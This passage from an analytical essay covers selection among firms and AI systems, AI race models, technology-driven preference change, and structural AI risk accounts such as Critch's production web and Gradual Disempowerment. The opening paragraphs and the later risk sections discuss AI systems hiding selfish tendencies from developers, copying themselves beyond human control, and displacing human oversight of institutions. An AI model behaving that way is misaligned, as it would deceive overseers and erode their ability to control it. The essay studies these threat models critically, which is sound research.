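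A system that understood how its developers select among systems might hide any selfish tendencies from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that did this would already be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Their argument does not rule out such deception, and they don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. An army could breed AI to be lethal, as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they began to copy themselves without human control and compete for computing power. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

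The comparison with dogs is a much better objection to Hendrycks's claim about selfish AI than to his claim that AI will displace people. Breeders select for what they want, and an employer may want software that does the work of twenty clerks. Even fully obedient software can put the clerks out of work, because they have no say in which software the employer buys. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, also calls an AI selfish if it helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder for humans to understand. Under such a broad definition, AI can displace people without any drive for dominance, as long as its buyers' interests differ from other people's.

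### Races in which firms copy the winners

In evolutionary game theory, each player in a game follows a fixed practice, and selection occurs because practices with higher payoffs attract more imitators. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* to study races for a large prize, building on the 2019 model already mentioned. The paper is about AI, but they expected the model to fit other races, such as the one for a Covid-19 vaccine.

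In the model, two teams race over many rounds. A team can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. A careless team, which always skips them, has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. For example, let *s* be 2 and ignore the small earnings along the way. Two safe teams then earn an average of 6 each per round. A safe team that races a careless one earns nothing, because the careless team finishes first. The table shows what a careless team earns.

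| Risk of disaster | Against a safe team | Against a careless team |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 1.2 |

At 60%, a team earns more by being careless, whatever the other team does, so carelessness spreads until everyone earns 4.8 instead of 6. At 80%, safe teams do better if more than two-thirds of all teams are safe, but careless teams do better when the two practices are equally common. At 90%, safe teams do better even when the two are equally common. At 40%, carelessness spreads and leaves the teams better off, earning 7.2 instead of 6.

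Han and colleagues derive general conditions for which behaviour prevails when the prize is large. Safety prevails if the risk *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, carelessness prevails and earns the teams more than safety would. Between these values, carelessness prevails although all the teams would earn more if they were all safe. With *s* = 2, this dilemma covers risks between 50% and about 83%.

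The teams in this model imitate one another rather than calculate their best choice. Now and then, a team compares its earnings with another's and copies that team with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other team earns and β is the intensity of selection. If a safe team earning 6 compares itself with a careless one earning 9.6, it switches with a probability of 59% when β is 0.1 and 97% when β is 1. When β is 0, the probability is 50% whatever the two teams earn.

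Copying the other team's behaviour does not help in this model, although it sustains cooperation in many repeated games. A team that starts safe and then copies a careless rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up, and the team that finishes second wins nothing.

Punishment can help safe teams. Han and colleagues let them slow down careless teams, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them, though this also slows the safe teams somewhat. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both teams, and the prize is large, safe teams that punish have the advantage throughout the dilemma. But the same punishment can also stop careless teams when the risk is low and speed would have been worth it. Safe teams can avoid this problem by instead rewarding one another with help that speeds them up.

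Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI companies. The first is that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. The model implies that carelessness is better at a risk of 40%, but this counts only the teams' earnings, and each team's gain of 1.2 might be tiny compared with the harm to bystanders. The second is that teams learn from how other races ended. This fits a series of competing AI products better than a single race to build the first transformative system, after which there may be nobody left to imitate the winner.

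Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled private regulators that AI companies must hire. Like the companies, the regulators copy whoever earns most. Good regulators spend more on inspection than poor ones, and companies behave safely if they see that their regulator is good. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because, once the companies are safe, good regulators earn no bounties and are replaced by regulators that don't inspect. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators for every company they oversee, unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. The government would have to be able to find such failures itself.

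### Objections and replies

In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose criticized biological analogies for the firm, including Alchian's. She argued that animals compete by nature because they breed until food runs short, whatever their motives, while new firms appear only because people hope to make money. Alchian therefore could not leave motives out, because without them there would be no competition to select among firms. Penrose also pointed out that firms can change their environment, for example by persuading customers or lobbying for a new law, and she thought this fit poorly with the idea that the environment selects them.

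This criticism doesn't refute the replicator equation, which requires only that growth rates differ, whatever the cause. But Penrose is right that an analyst has to find those rates by other means. If the companies with paper maps persuaded parliament to tax routing software, they might start to grow faster than the companies that use it, and the equation would not have predicted the tax. Selection can explain what follows from given advantages, but the actors' aims help explain the advantages themselves.

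States rarely die, as Waltz himself remarked, so selection among them is slow. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000, with very few violent deaths after 1945. Suppose that one state in 200 dies each year and that a better kind of army halves the risk. If 1% of states had such an army at first and no other state copied it, it would take more than 1,800 years for half of the surviving states to have one.

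Dafoe replies that people anticipate selection. Aircraft designers eliminate bad designs cheaply by testing wings in a wind tunnel, rather than building planes and watching them crash. Governments similarly imagine what a stronger neighbour could do and adopt its methods before it attacks. Including anticipation makes the theory more realistic but, as Dafoe acknowledges, harder to test, because a critic could say that governments are acting on an ideology of military greatness instead.

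One test is whether governments adopt technology faster when they have more to fear. *Technological Change and the International System* looked at more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty key technologies between 1820 and 2009. It found that countries adopted them faster when power was spread among more states, which made competition stronger. This supports Dafoe's theory, but there is only one international system, so the number of independent tests is far smaller than 90,000. The result also supports a version of the theory in which leaders foresee danger, and much of the explanation then comes from payoffs and expectations.

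Selection can also be weak among firms. The economist Chad Syverson reported in 2011 that within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. A gap this large could not persist if competition quickly removed unproductive plants. Selection is probably weaker still where a government, a patent or a rich owner protects a firm. But protection costs somebody money, and it ends when they can't or won't keep paying, as it did for Britain's local power companies. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects premodern societies with unusual technologies, concludes that its cases make the range of workable paths look wider than people usually assume. These cases are compatible with selection if the societies faced little competition, but somebody would have to show that for each one.

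It is also unclear what firms inherit. Genes pass from parent to offspring, but a company's routines can change whenever it hires a new manager. Hendrycks replies that selection only requires each version to resemble the one before it. He appeals to the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average value across a population into two parts. One part comes from members with more of the trait growing at a different rate from those with less, and the other comes from changes within individual members.

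The second part can outweigh the first. Suppose two AI companies have equal budgets, and one spends 10% of its budget on safety while the other spends nothing. Over a year, the careful company does not grow and the careless one grows by 20%. If both keep spending the same percentages on safety, the share of the industry's spending that goes to safety falls from 5% to 4.5%. But if the careless company, now larger and more visible, begins to spend 2% on safety, the industry's share rises to 5.6%. So growth rates alone are not enough to predict whether that share will rise or fall.

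Finally, selection can be used to explain any outcome after the fact. If the fittest are defined as those that survive, saying that they survived because they were fit explains nothing. Alchian knew that luck could also produce survivors. If a thousand firms each tossed a coin once a year for ten years, about one of them would win every toss, and people would probably credit its strategy. The remedy is to measure the advantage before the outcome is known. An engineer can measure how much fuel the routing software saves, and an accountant can estimate how much faster that lets a company grow. If the software then fails to spread at about that rate, the explanation is wrong.

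### How fast is fast enough

An advantage has to last long enough for selection to act on it. If the haulage software becomes obsolete after five years, companies growing by 20% a year will have increased their share of lorries from 1% to only 1.5%, while companies growing by 100% a year will have reached 17%. Selection also takes less time when the starting share is larger. If software already planned the routes of 20% of lorries, companies growing by 20% a year would reach half in 16 years instead of 53.

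Copying can spread a method much faster than growth can. Suppose every company has the same number of lorries, and once a year each owner looks at one other company chosen at random and copies its method if it is more profitable. If 1% of companies have the software at first, more than half have it after seven years, though no company has grown faster than another or gone out of business. This works only if owners can see what makes a rival successful, and a rival's software is easier to see than the way its staff cooperate.

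Selection is probably too slow to explain much about states unless they copy one another. It is a better explanation for industries where successful firms can expand quickly and rivals can see why they succeed. Software is one such industry, because a company can serve a new customer without building another factory. Faster growth also gives governments less time to act. If companies whose routing software sends lorries through villages grow by 20%, Parliament has half a century to notice the problem, but if they grow by 100%, it has only about eight years.

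Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to be faster still, because developers or the systems themselves could produce new versions in minutes, and millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. But the number of generations matters only if better versions are selected over worse ones in each generation. If customers choose between suppliers once a year, their choices select among AI systems once a year, however many versions the suppliers produce in between. A developer's automated tests could select among versions every minute, but they would select for whatever the developer had decided to measure. Systems that copied themselves and competed for computing power would be under constant selection, and nobody would decide which traits it favored.

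## When technology changes what people want

A job applicant with a writing tool still wants the job, and a firm that saves money by rushing its product still wants profit. The models of races, signals and thresholds start from aims like these and predict what happens when an act becomes easier. Mediation theory holds that technologies also change what their users want and which choices they think they face. If that is right, an affordance does more than make an act easier, and predictions based on people's old aims may fail.

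### What an ultrasound scan changes

Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, applies the claim to the scans that Dutch clinics then offered to every pregnant couple. A scan at 10 to 12 weeks dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fetus's neck, which was used, usually with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. A scan at 20 weeks checked the fetus's whole body for defects, early enough for an abortion, which Dutch law allowed under certain conditions until the 24th week.

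Verbeek argues that an ultrasound image affects parents before they make any decision. A fetus of 11 weeks is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn and seems to float without its mother's body around it. Parents come to see it as a separate person and often put the printed image in the baby album. The measurements also make it a possible patient, with a known risk of disease. A defect that parents would once have discovered at birth becomes something they could have prevented.

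The scan gives only an uncertain estimate of risk, so parents must decide whether to seek a definite answer through amniocentesis, a test of the fluid in the womb that Verbeek says causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Suppose 10,000 women each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a child with Down's syndrome. If all of them took the test, doctors would find about 10 affected fetuses and about 40 women would miscarry. Verbeek concludes that, for many parents, ruling out Down's syndrome seems to matter more than the risk of losing a healthy child. An economist would call this a preference, but Verbeek adds that many couples never chose to be in a position where they had to weigh the two.

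The scan can make parents more or less likely to choose abortion. It gives them a chance to prevent suffering, but it also strengthens their attachment to the fetus, which is why campaigners against abortion use the images. Verbeek reports that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip, but his source is a newspaper article. There is therefore a stronger case that the scan changes what parents see than that it changes what they do in any particular way.

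### From one scan to a norm

A couple who refuse a prenatal scan today are making a choice that a couple in 1950 did not face. According to Verbeek, the usual view in society is now that not checking is irresponsible. Even a couple who have the scan only to learn the due date may find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face.

Verbeek describes this norm without tracing how it arose, but a simple example shows one way it could have. Suppose 40 of every 100 couples want the scan and gain 1 from having it. The other 60 would rather not know and lose 2 if they have it. Couples who refuse also meet disapproval, and lose 4 times the share of couples who have the scan. If only the 40 have it, refusing means losing 1.6 rather than 2, so the other 60 refuse. If everybody has it, a couple who refused would lose 4, so nobody refuses. Both patterns are equilibria.

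A person choosing alone cannot lose from an extra option, because they can ignore it, but the 60 reluctant couples do lose from the scan. Compared with before it existed, each couple is worse off by 1.6 if scans are uncommon and by 2 if they are universal, although nobody has forced them to do anything. The keen couples cause this loss simply by having the scan, which makes it an externality.

In the example, the reluctant couples give in once more than half of all couples have the scan. A health service that routinely offers it to everyone could easily push the share past that point. Some laws go further and require a woman to have a scan and be shown the images before an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* argues that these laws oblige her to recognise the fetus as a being for whom she is responsible. Lyster-Clausen (2017) reports in *Exploring the Non-Medical Ultrasound Scan* that scans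 with no medical purpose have become a common part of pregnancy in Denmark.

Drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, Verbeek suggests a remedy for individuals, which is that parents decide deliberately how the scan will shape them. They might use it only to find out the due date, accept an estimate of risk but refuse amniocentesis, treat every test as an explicit choice, or refuse scans altogether. In the example, none of this would reduce the disapproval that a refusing couple faces, because one couple changes the share by only one in a hundred. Verbeek acknowledges that couples have to accept the availability of screening as given. A health service can change that availability because it decides what to offer.

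### What fixed preferences leave out

The example explains a norm without any change in what people want, as the 60 reluctant couples still dislike the scan when they all have it. Many economists think they don't need to explain changes in wants. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes Milton Friedman's defence of taking wants as fixed, which he called "primarily a case of division of labor". Psychologists would explain where wants come from, and economists would work out their consequences. This is reasonable when wants change for reasons unrelated to the matter under study, but less so when the technology under study changes them.

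Suppose that 11 of the 60 reluctant couples see their friends' pictures and begin to want the scan. Now 51 couples want it and refusing costs 2.04, so the other 49 give in without changing their minds. An analyst who assumed fixed preferences would have expected only 40% of couples to keep having the scan. Explaining the whole rise by a change in preferences would be wrong for 49 of the 60 couples.

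To tell the two groups apart, someone would have to remove the disapproval. The 49 would then refuse again and the 11 would not. The economist Bowles (1998) uses a similar criterion in *Endogenous Preferences*, where he treats preferences as reasons for behaviour that people carry from the situation where they acquired them into others.

An economist could still say that the 11 couples wanted a healthy child all along and had only learned that the scan would help. Almost any change in wants can be redescribed as a change in beliefs, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions. If only the couples' beliefs had changed, good evidence that the scan was unreliable should put them off it.

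A change in wants also makes it hard to say whether people are better off, because it is not obvious whether their old or new preferences should count. By their old preferences, the 11 couples lose 2 each from having the scan, and by their new ones they gain 1 each. Bowles argues that if a policy changes preferences, nobody can coherently evaluate it without taking that change into account.

Standard models also assume that people can already rank any options they are given. Before the scan, probably few couples had a settled view on whether to end a pregnancy at 20 weeks because of a cleft lip. In a study of the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death, van de Poel argues that moral uncertainty causes part of the disruption from new technologies. A model that assigns a fixed value to an outcome a couple has never considered leaves out the period in which they do not know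 what they want.

### How wants change

Bowles writes about markets and other economic institutions, but much of his account could apply to devices too. He thinks people acquire most preferences the way they acquire an accent, unintentionally and mainly from those around them. Institutions affect this process by changing how people see a choice, what motivates them, which norms are worth following, what tasks they do all day and how they bring up children. He concedes that the evidence for most of these effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic.

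In a 1965 experiment, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and measured their attitudes to apparently unrelated matters. In less than four hours, the tasks changed people's beliefs about how best to organise a work group, and even their abstract values concerning the individual and society. This shows that an activity can shift people's values without anyone arguing for the new ones, though the shift might reverse just as quickly.

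An experiment on whether AI changes what people want would also have to separate changes in taste from changes in behaviour. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers told more similar stories when they had GPT-4's help, but that does not show that anyone's taste had changed. Suppose researchers gave half of a group of readers an AI system that recommends books. Before the experiment, 30% of each half choose fantasy, and while the system is available, 50% of its users do. The researchers then take the system away and check again some weeks later. If 31% of its former users still choose fantasy, the system changed their behaviour while they had it, but if 45% do, it probably changed their taste.

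Other changes in what people want take a generation. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) models how contraception changed attitudes to premarital sex. In the model, parents want the best for their children and weigh the benefit of teaching them sexual restraint against the effort. Churches and states stigmatise premarital sex, partly to limit what they spend on supporting children born outside marriage. As contraception improves, parents, churches and states all have less reason to discourage premarital sex.

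An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose parents who lecture a teenager on chastity reduce the chance of premarital sex from 50% to 10%. Sex leads to pregnancy in 40% of cases, and parents regard a pregnancy as a loss of 100. The lecture prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16, which outweighs the effort and quarrels, a loss of 7. If contraception reduces the risk of pregnancy to 15%, the lecture prevents a loss of only 6, so parents stop giving it, children grow up with less sense of shame, and the chance of premarital sex returns to 50%. The share of teenagers who become pregnant rises from 4% to 7.5%, whereas an analyst who expected teenagers to behave as before would have predicted a fall to 1.5%. If contraception instead reduced the risk to 5%, the share would fall to 2.5%, so the change in morals reverses the effect only when the improvement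 in contraception is moderate.

In this kind of model, children's wants change because their parents continue to dislike unplanned pregnancies as much as before. The method still assumes fixed preferences, but for the parents instead of the children.

Philosophers who study technology and moral change are less confident that one mechanism explains it. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Steinert examines four historical episodes in which the morals of whole groups changed radically, and finds several mechanisms and some general patterns. According to *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), the moral effects of a technology also depend on concepts such as brain death and reproductive autonomy. A ventilator can keep a body breathing after the brain has stopped working. Whether a doctor who switches it off has let a patient die depends on whether people count that patient as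 already dead, so two societies with the same machine could reach different norms.

### What individual rationality leaves open

Even if everyone's wants stayed fixed, economists could not always add them up. Their standard theory of aggregation concerns markets, where people trade at going prices. Between 1972 and 1976, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that rational individuals need not produce an orderly market.

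A market can move away from its equilibrium even when people's wants are consistent. Suppose Ann owns 120 loaves and Ben owns 120 bottles of wine. Ann always wants two loaves with each bottle, and Ben wants two bottles with each loaf. If a loaf costs one bottle, Ann keeps 80 loaves and buys 40 bottles, Ben keeps 80 bottles and buys 40 loaves, and nothing is left over. If a loaf costs two bottles, Ann is richer because she owns the bread, and she wants to keep 96 loaves. Ben wants 30. Together they want 126 loaves when there are only 120, so the price rises further. If a loaf costs half a bottle, they want only 108 loaves between them, and the price falls further. One bottle per loaf is an equilibrium, but after any disturbance the market moves away from it. This hurts Ben if bread has become more expensive and Ann if it has become cheaper.

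The general result concerns excess demand, which is how much people want of each good at given prices beyond what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties of a rational consumer's excess demand are certain to hold for the total:

- It changes without jumps as prices change.
- Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what they have.
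- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that for any function with these properties, however irregular, there is a group of rational consumers whose excess demands add up to it, as long as no price is too close to zero. The function may equal zero at many prices, each of which is an equilibrium. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the result still holds if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

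Many macroeconomists avoid the problem by treating all consumers as one "representative individual", because a single rational consumer has a unique and stable equilibrium. Kirman thinks this approach deserves "a decent burial". One of his objections is that a policy usually affects people differently, so a representative whose choices matched the total before the policy may not match it afterwards. A limit on borrowing to buy shares, for example, restricts only some investors. Another objection is that the representative can prefer one situation when every actual person prefers the other, as in an example Michael Jerison constructed in 1984. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv show that a representative with the same kind of preferences as the population exists only under strong restrictions, one of which is that each person's satisfaction rises in proportion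 to what they receive.

The ultrasound example has a similar problem. If all 100 couples have the scan, a researcher who judged by the total would conclude that the typical couple wants it, although 60 do not.

The theorem shows what can happen rather than what usually does, and some facts about the population can restore order. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, demand for each good falls as its price rises and the equilibrium is unique and stable, though Kirman considers this income distribution unrealistic. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, it is enough that people's preferences differ very widely and that nobody spends more than they have. In both cases, order comes from how people differ, as it partly did in Granovetter's crowds, and not from each person's rationality.

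The theorem also does not apply directly to games such as the one between two firms that test or rush, where the analyst writes down every payoff. But several of those games had more than one equilibrium too, so individual behaviour alone cannot determine their outcome. History can help determine it. Debreu showed that a market's equilibria are normally separate from one another, so an economy that starts at one might be expected to stay near it after a small change. Kirman warns that this argument is full of pitfalls. The market of Ann and Ben illustrates one, because even a small disturbance there starts a large movement.

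Institutions can also select an equilibrium. Ann and Ben might agree to fix the price at one bottle, and a health service can decide whether to offer expectant parents the scan as a routine appointment or only on request. Kirman wants economists to study such direct dealings between people, including how they exchange information, build reputations and form groups to bargain.

### Three ways to combine the theories

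Affordance theory can supply the inputs for economic models, but those models may leave out some of a technology's effects. A researcher would find out which acts a technology makes easier, and for whom, and an economist would translate the findings into costs and options and calculate an equilibrium. This works well for the writing tool on Freelancer.com, since nothing suggests that its launch changed how much applicants wanted jobs. It would miss much of the ultrasound case. A model can include the cost of a scan and the accuracy of its estimate, but it has no obvious place for parents' tendency to see a person on the screen, which may determine what they do with the estimate.

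Someone who takes mediation theory literally could object that the two approaches are incompatible. In Verbeek's account, people and their world constitute each other through technology, so no chooser exists beforehand with a complete set of wants, and it makes no sense to calculate what "the same" couple gains from a scan. This objection is strongest for judgments of welfare, as the 11 couples who changed their minds show, and weaker for prediction. Verbeek himself describes parents who refuse the scan because they do not want to be in a position to decide about their unborn child's life. They want this before any scan, so an analyst can predict that they will refuse unless the disapproval becomes too strong.

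A combined account lets preferences and payoffs change together. Bowles offers a model in which people hold one of two traits and pass them on, partly according to how well each trait pays and partly by conformity. The mix of traits stops changing when

ασ(*p* − *k*)/(1 − α) = *b*ᵧ − *b*ₓ

Here *p* is the share of people with trait *x*, and *b*ₓ and *b*ᵧ are the payoffs to the two traits. The parameter α is the weight on conformity, σ is the strength of conformity, and *k* is the value of *p* at which conformity favours neither trait.

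Let *x* be the conviction that responsible parents have the scan, and suppose that holding it lowers a person's payoff by 0.2. With α and *k* at one half and σ at 1, the two sides are equal when *p* is 70%. If fewer people than that hold the conviction, it dies out. If more do, it spreads to everyone, although those who hold it are worse off. If a cheaper scanner halves the disadvantage to 0.1, the dividing line moves to 60%. A conviction held by 65% of people, which would have died out before, now spreads to everyone. Because people conform, a small change in payoff has changed what everyone wants.

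In the case Bowles describes, a trait becomes less advantageous as it spreads, so the population settles at a stable mixture of traits. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* takes a related approach to whole economies, with people's attitudes to risk depending on how much markets expose them to it.

The combined account is the most complete and the easiest to misuse. An analyst who can adjust both preferences and payoffs can fit almost any outcome, so estimates of conformity and preference change have to come from separate evidence, such as how people behave once the pressure or the tool is gone. The account still describes a change in perception only by its effect on choices. Explaining why parents who see a picture begin to feel responsible would take philosophical work or interviews.

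Modelling changes in wants is worth the extra complication when wants change about as fast as behaviour. Two firms deciding this month whether to rush a product will probably still want profit next month, so an economist can treat their aims as fixed. Contraception and ultrasound have been in use long enough for their first users to raise children, who learned what was normal from parents whose choices the technology had already changed.

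## How accounts of structural AI risk connect individuals to populations

Some writers on AI risk argue that ordinary uses of AI, none of them malicious or faulty, could together cause humanity to lose control of its own institutions. This claim is about whole societies over decades, so it depends on all five links from affordance to population. The main accounts published since 2019 argue for some of these links and assume others.

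### Kilian's causes and feedback loops

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) draws on research into complex systems and divides structural risks into three groups: prior causes in the structure of society, prior causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. In the Uber crash, the pressure on the engineers was a cause in the structure of society, and the brake they thought was too sensitive was a cause in the AI system. A feedback loop would have begun if rivals had noticed Uber's smoother rides and switched off their own brakes.

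In this framework, structural forces influence both misuse and accidents, so these are not alternatives to structural risk. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also treats AI risks as chains of events that depend on one another. Kilian expects unchecked AI development to destabilise trust, shift power and weaken people's ability to make their own decisions.

A classification helps an analyst find feedback loops, but a loop's strength matters more than its existence. Suppose one company's cut in precautions leads its rivals to make a further cut half as large, which leads to another cut half as large as that, and so on. The cuts add up to twice the original one. If each cut is 90% as large as the one before, they add up to ten times the original, and if each is at least as large as the one before, they continue until no precautions are left. Kilian proposes scenario mapping and simulation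 as the next steps, and these could help to estimate a loop's strength.

### Critch's agent-agnostic processes

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives at the same place.

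His main example is an imagined economy called the "production web". Companies adopt software that can do managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. People enjoy cheap goods and generous redundancy pay. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

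Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way, because competitive pressure to produce keeps removing whatever is slower. Critch chose the endings as well as the details, so these versions do not test whether the process is robust. A test would have to vary the strength of competition and see whether the outcome changed.

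Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, describes a process as agent-agnostic when roles and market structure explain it better than the choices of particular firms do. The prisoner's dilemma between firms fits this description because replacing a firm's owner changes nothing, but in the assurance game a trustworthy new owner could change the outcome for both firms.

Critch's two examples differ in the same way. Each walker wants to go where the others go, so, as he points out, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to change its plans than to persuade one person to leave it. In the production web, a company gains by automating even if all the others have agreed not to, so persuasion would fail without enforcement. He recommends reducing competitive pressure, but says researchers still have to work out how much is tolerable.

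Critch's production web story also depends on faulty software, not only on competition. The companies in it pursue opaque objectives that early training left in their software. If every company's software did exactly what its shareholders wanted, the profits would belong to people, who would pay to keep their water drinkable. Because the story involves this fault, the production web is not a purely structural risk in the narrow sense that excludes malfunction.

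### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other, which they think matters more, is that the systems need people to run, and so have to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative.

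In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of total spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work, wages and consumer spending would shrink, leaving companies with less reason to care what people want. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because automated companies outbid them.

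A similar argument applies to governments. If a government raises 70 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on wages, a protest in which a tenth of all workers stop work costs it 7 dollars. If wages later supply only 10 of every 100 dollars, the same protest costs it 1 dollar, even though workers still have the right to strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, whereas automated replacements might not. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

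They argue that selection has limited harmful ideas in culture, because ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems can create and pass on ideas without people, this limit no longer applies. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then easily imitate it. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because machines could reproduce it.

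Kulveit and colleagues do not expect the three systems to correct one another, because one system can influence another for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one system may also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state at a time when it no longer needs them.

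*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a feedback loop that starts with culture, in which distorted values produce bad politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts values further. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. It cites only one essay from 2014 for this, which is too little support for so large a claim.

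### The accounts against the five links

Two other accounts are shorter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that companies will replace managers with AI to avoid an immediate disadvantage, and will then be unable to remove it without risking collapse, much as nobody can switch off a power grid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the route as a hazard (AI with general capabilities), an event (AI displaces human labour) and a consequence (humans lose autonomy), but leaves out how other firms respond.

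| Account | Act becomes easier | Actors do it more | Others' payoffs change | Behaviour settles | Pattern lasts or spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, on nuclear deterrence | Supposed | Assumed | Argued | Argued for one crisis | Left open |
| Critch | Supposed | Argued from competition | Argued from competition | Told as a story | Argued from dependence |
| Kilian | Treated as a cause | Assumed | Argued for trust and power | Left to simulation | Argued from feedback loops |
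| Kulveit and colleagues | Argued | Argued from cost and scale | Argued from competition | Assumed | Argued, with historical parallels |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Assumed | Argued from competition | Argued from competition | Assumed | Argued from dependence |

All five accounts argue that AI changes what others gain or lose, but none calculates what behaviour eventually becomes stable. The race models calculate this, but only for a few teams or firms and with invented payoffs.

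### The pressure on companies to replace people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against companies that hand control to AI, and perhaps to go out of business.

AI makes it easier to run a company with fewer people. There is good evidence of this for some tasks, such as writing code and drafting letters. For choosing investments or allocating resources, Kulveit and colleagues cite two business books, published in 2017 and 2022, and predict that AI will eventually decide better and faster than people. Most of the evidence is about doing the work rather than having authority over it.

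Companies must then let AI make decisions more often. According to a presentation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but they use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These estimates date from 2024, before coding agents became common, so the current share of hours is probably higher. They also do not show how often the AI made the decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Either figure would be much better evidence for this link than the number of users.

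The argument's next step, a change in other companies' payoffs, depends on details it leaves out. Suppose accountants charge $100 for a tax return that costs them $90 to prepare if a person checks the software's work and $70 if nobody does. Without the check, one return in a hundred contains an error that costs the client $3,000, or $30 per return on average. If accountants must repay the whole loss, an unchecked return costs them $100 on average, so every firm keeps the check.

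If the law limits compensation to $1,000, an unchecked return costs the firm only $80. A firm that drops the check can cut its price to $85 and still make $5. A firm that keeps the check must either match that price and lose $5 on every return, or lose clients. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure.

But a client who pays $85 for an unchecked return also loses an average of $20 that nobody repays, so a checked return for $100 is the better buy. The careful firm loses clients only if they cannot tell which firms check. The pressure depends on who pays for mistakes and on whether clients have a signal they can trust, and a government or a professional body can change both.

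If clients cannot tell which firms check, no firm ends up checking. Competition pushes the price down towards $80, but clients also lose $20 on average, so they are no better off than before. Firms have lost their $10 profit, and none can bring back the check alone. In the version where accountants repay the whole loss, every firm keeps checking even with the same software. Kulveit and colleagues assume that companies that resist will eventually disappear, but real competition is often slow to remove them, as the lasting productivity gaps between American plants suggest.

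The pattern could last because people lose the ability to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for tasks that AI may soon do, even before it can do them. If accountancy firms hired no trainees for twenty years, few people would be able to carry out the check if a law restored it. The finding that research teams using AI have 31% fewer junior scientists fits this account but does not show that expected automation was the reason. Companies that had profited from dropping the check could also lobby to keep the limit on compensation, extending the pattern from the economy into politics. Companies already lobby in this way, but nobody has traced a case from automation to lobbying to more automation.

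### Attempts to measure and model disempowerment

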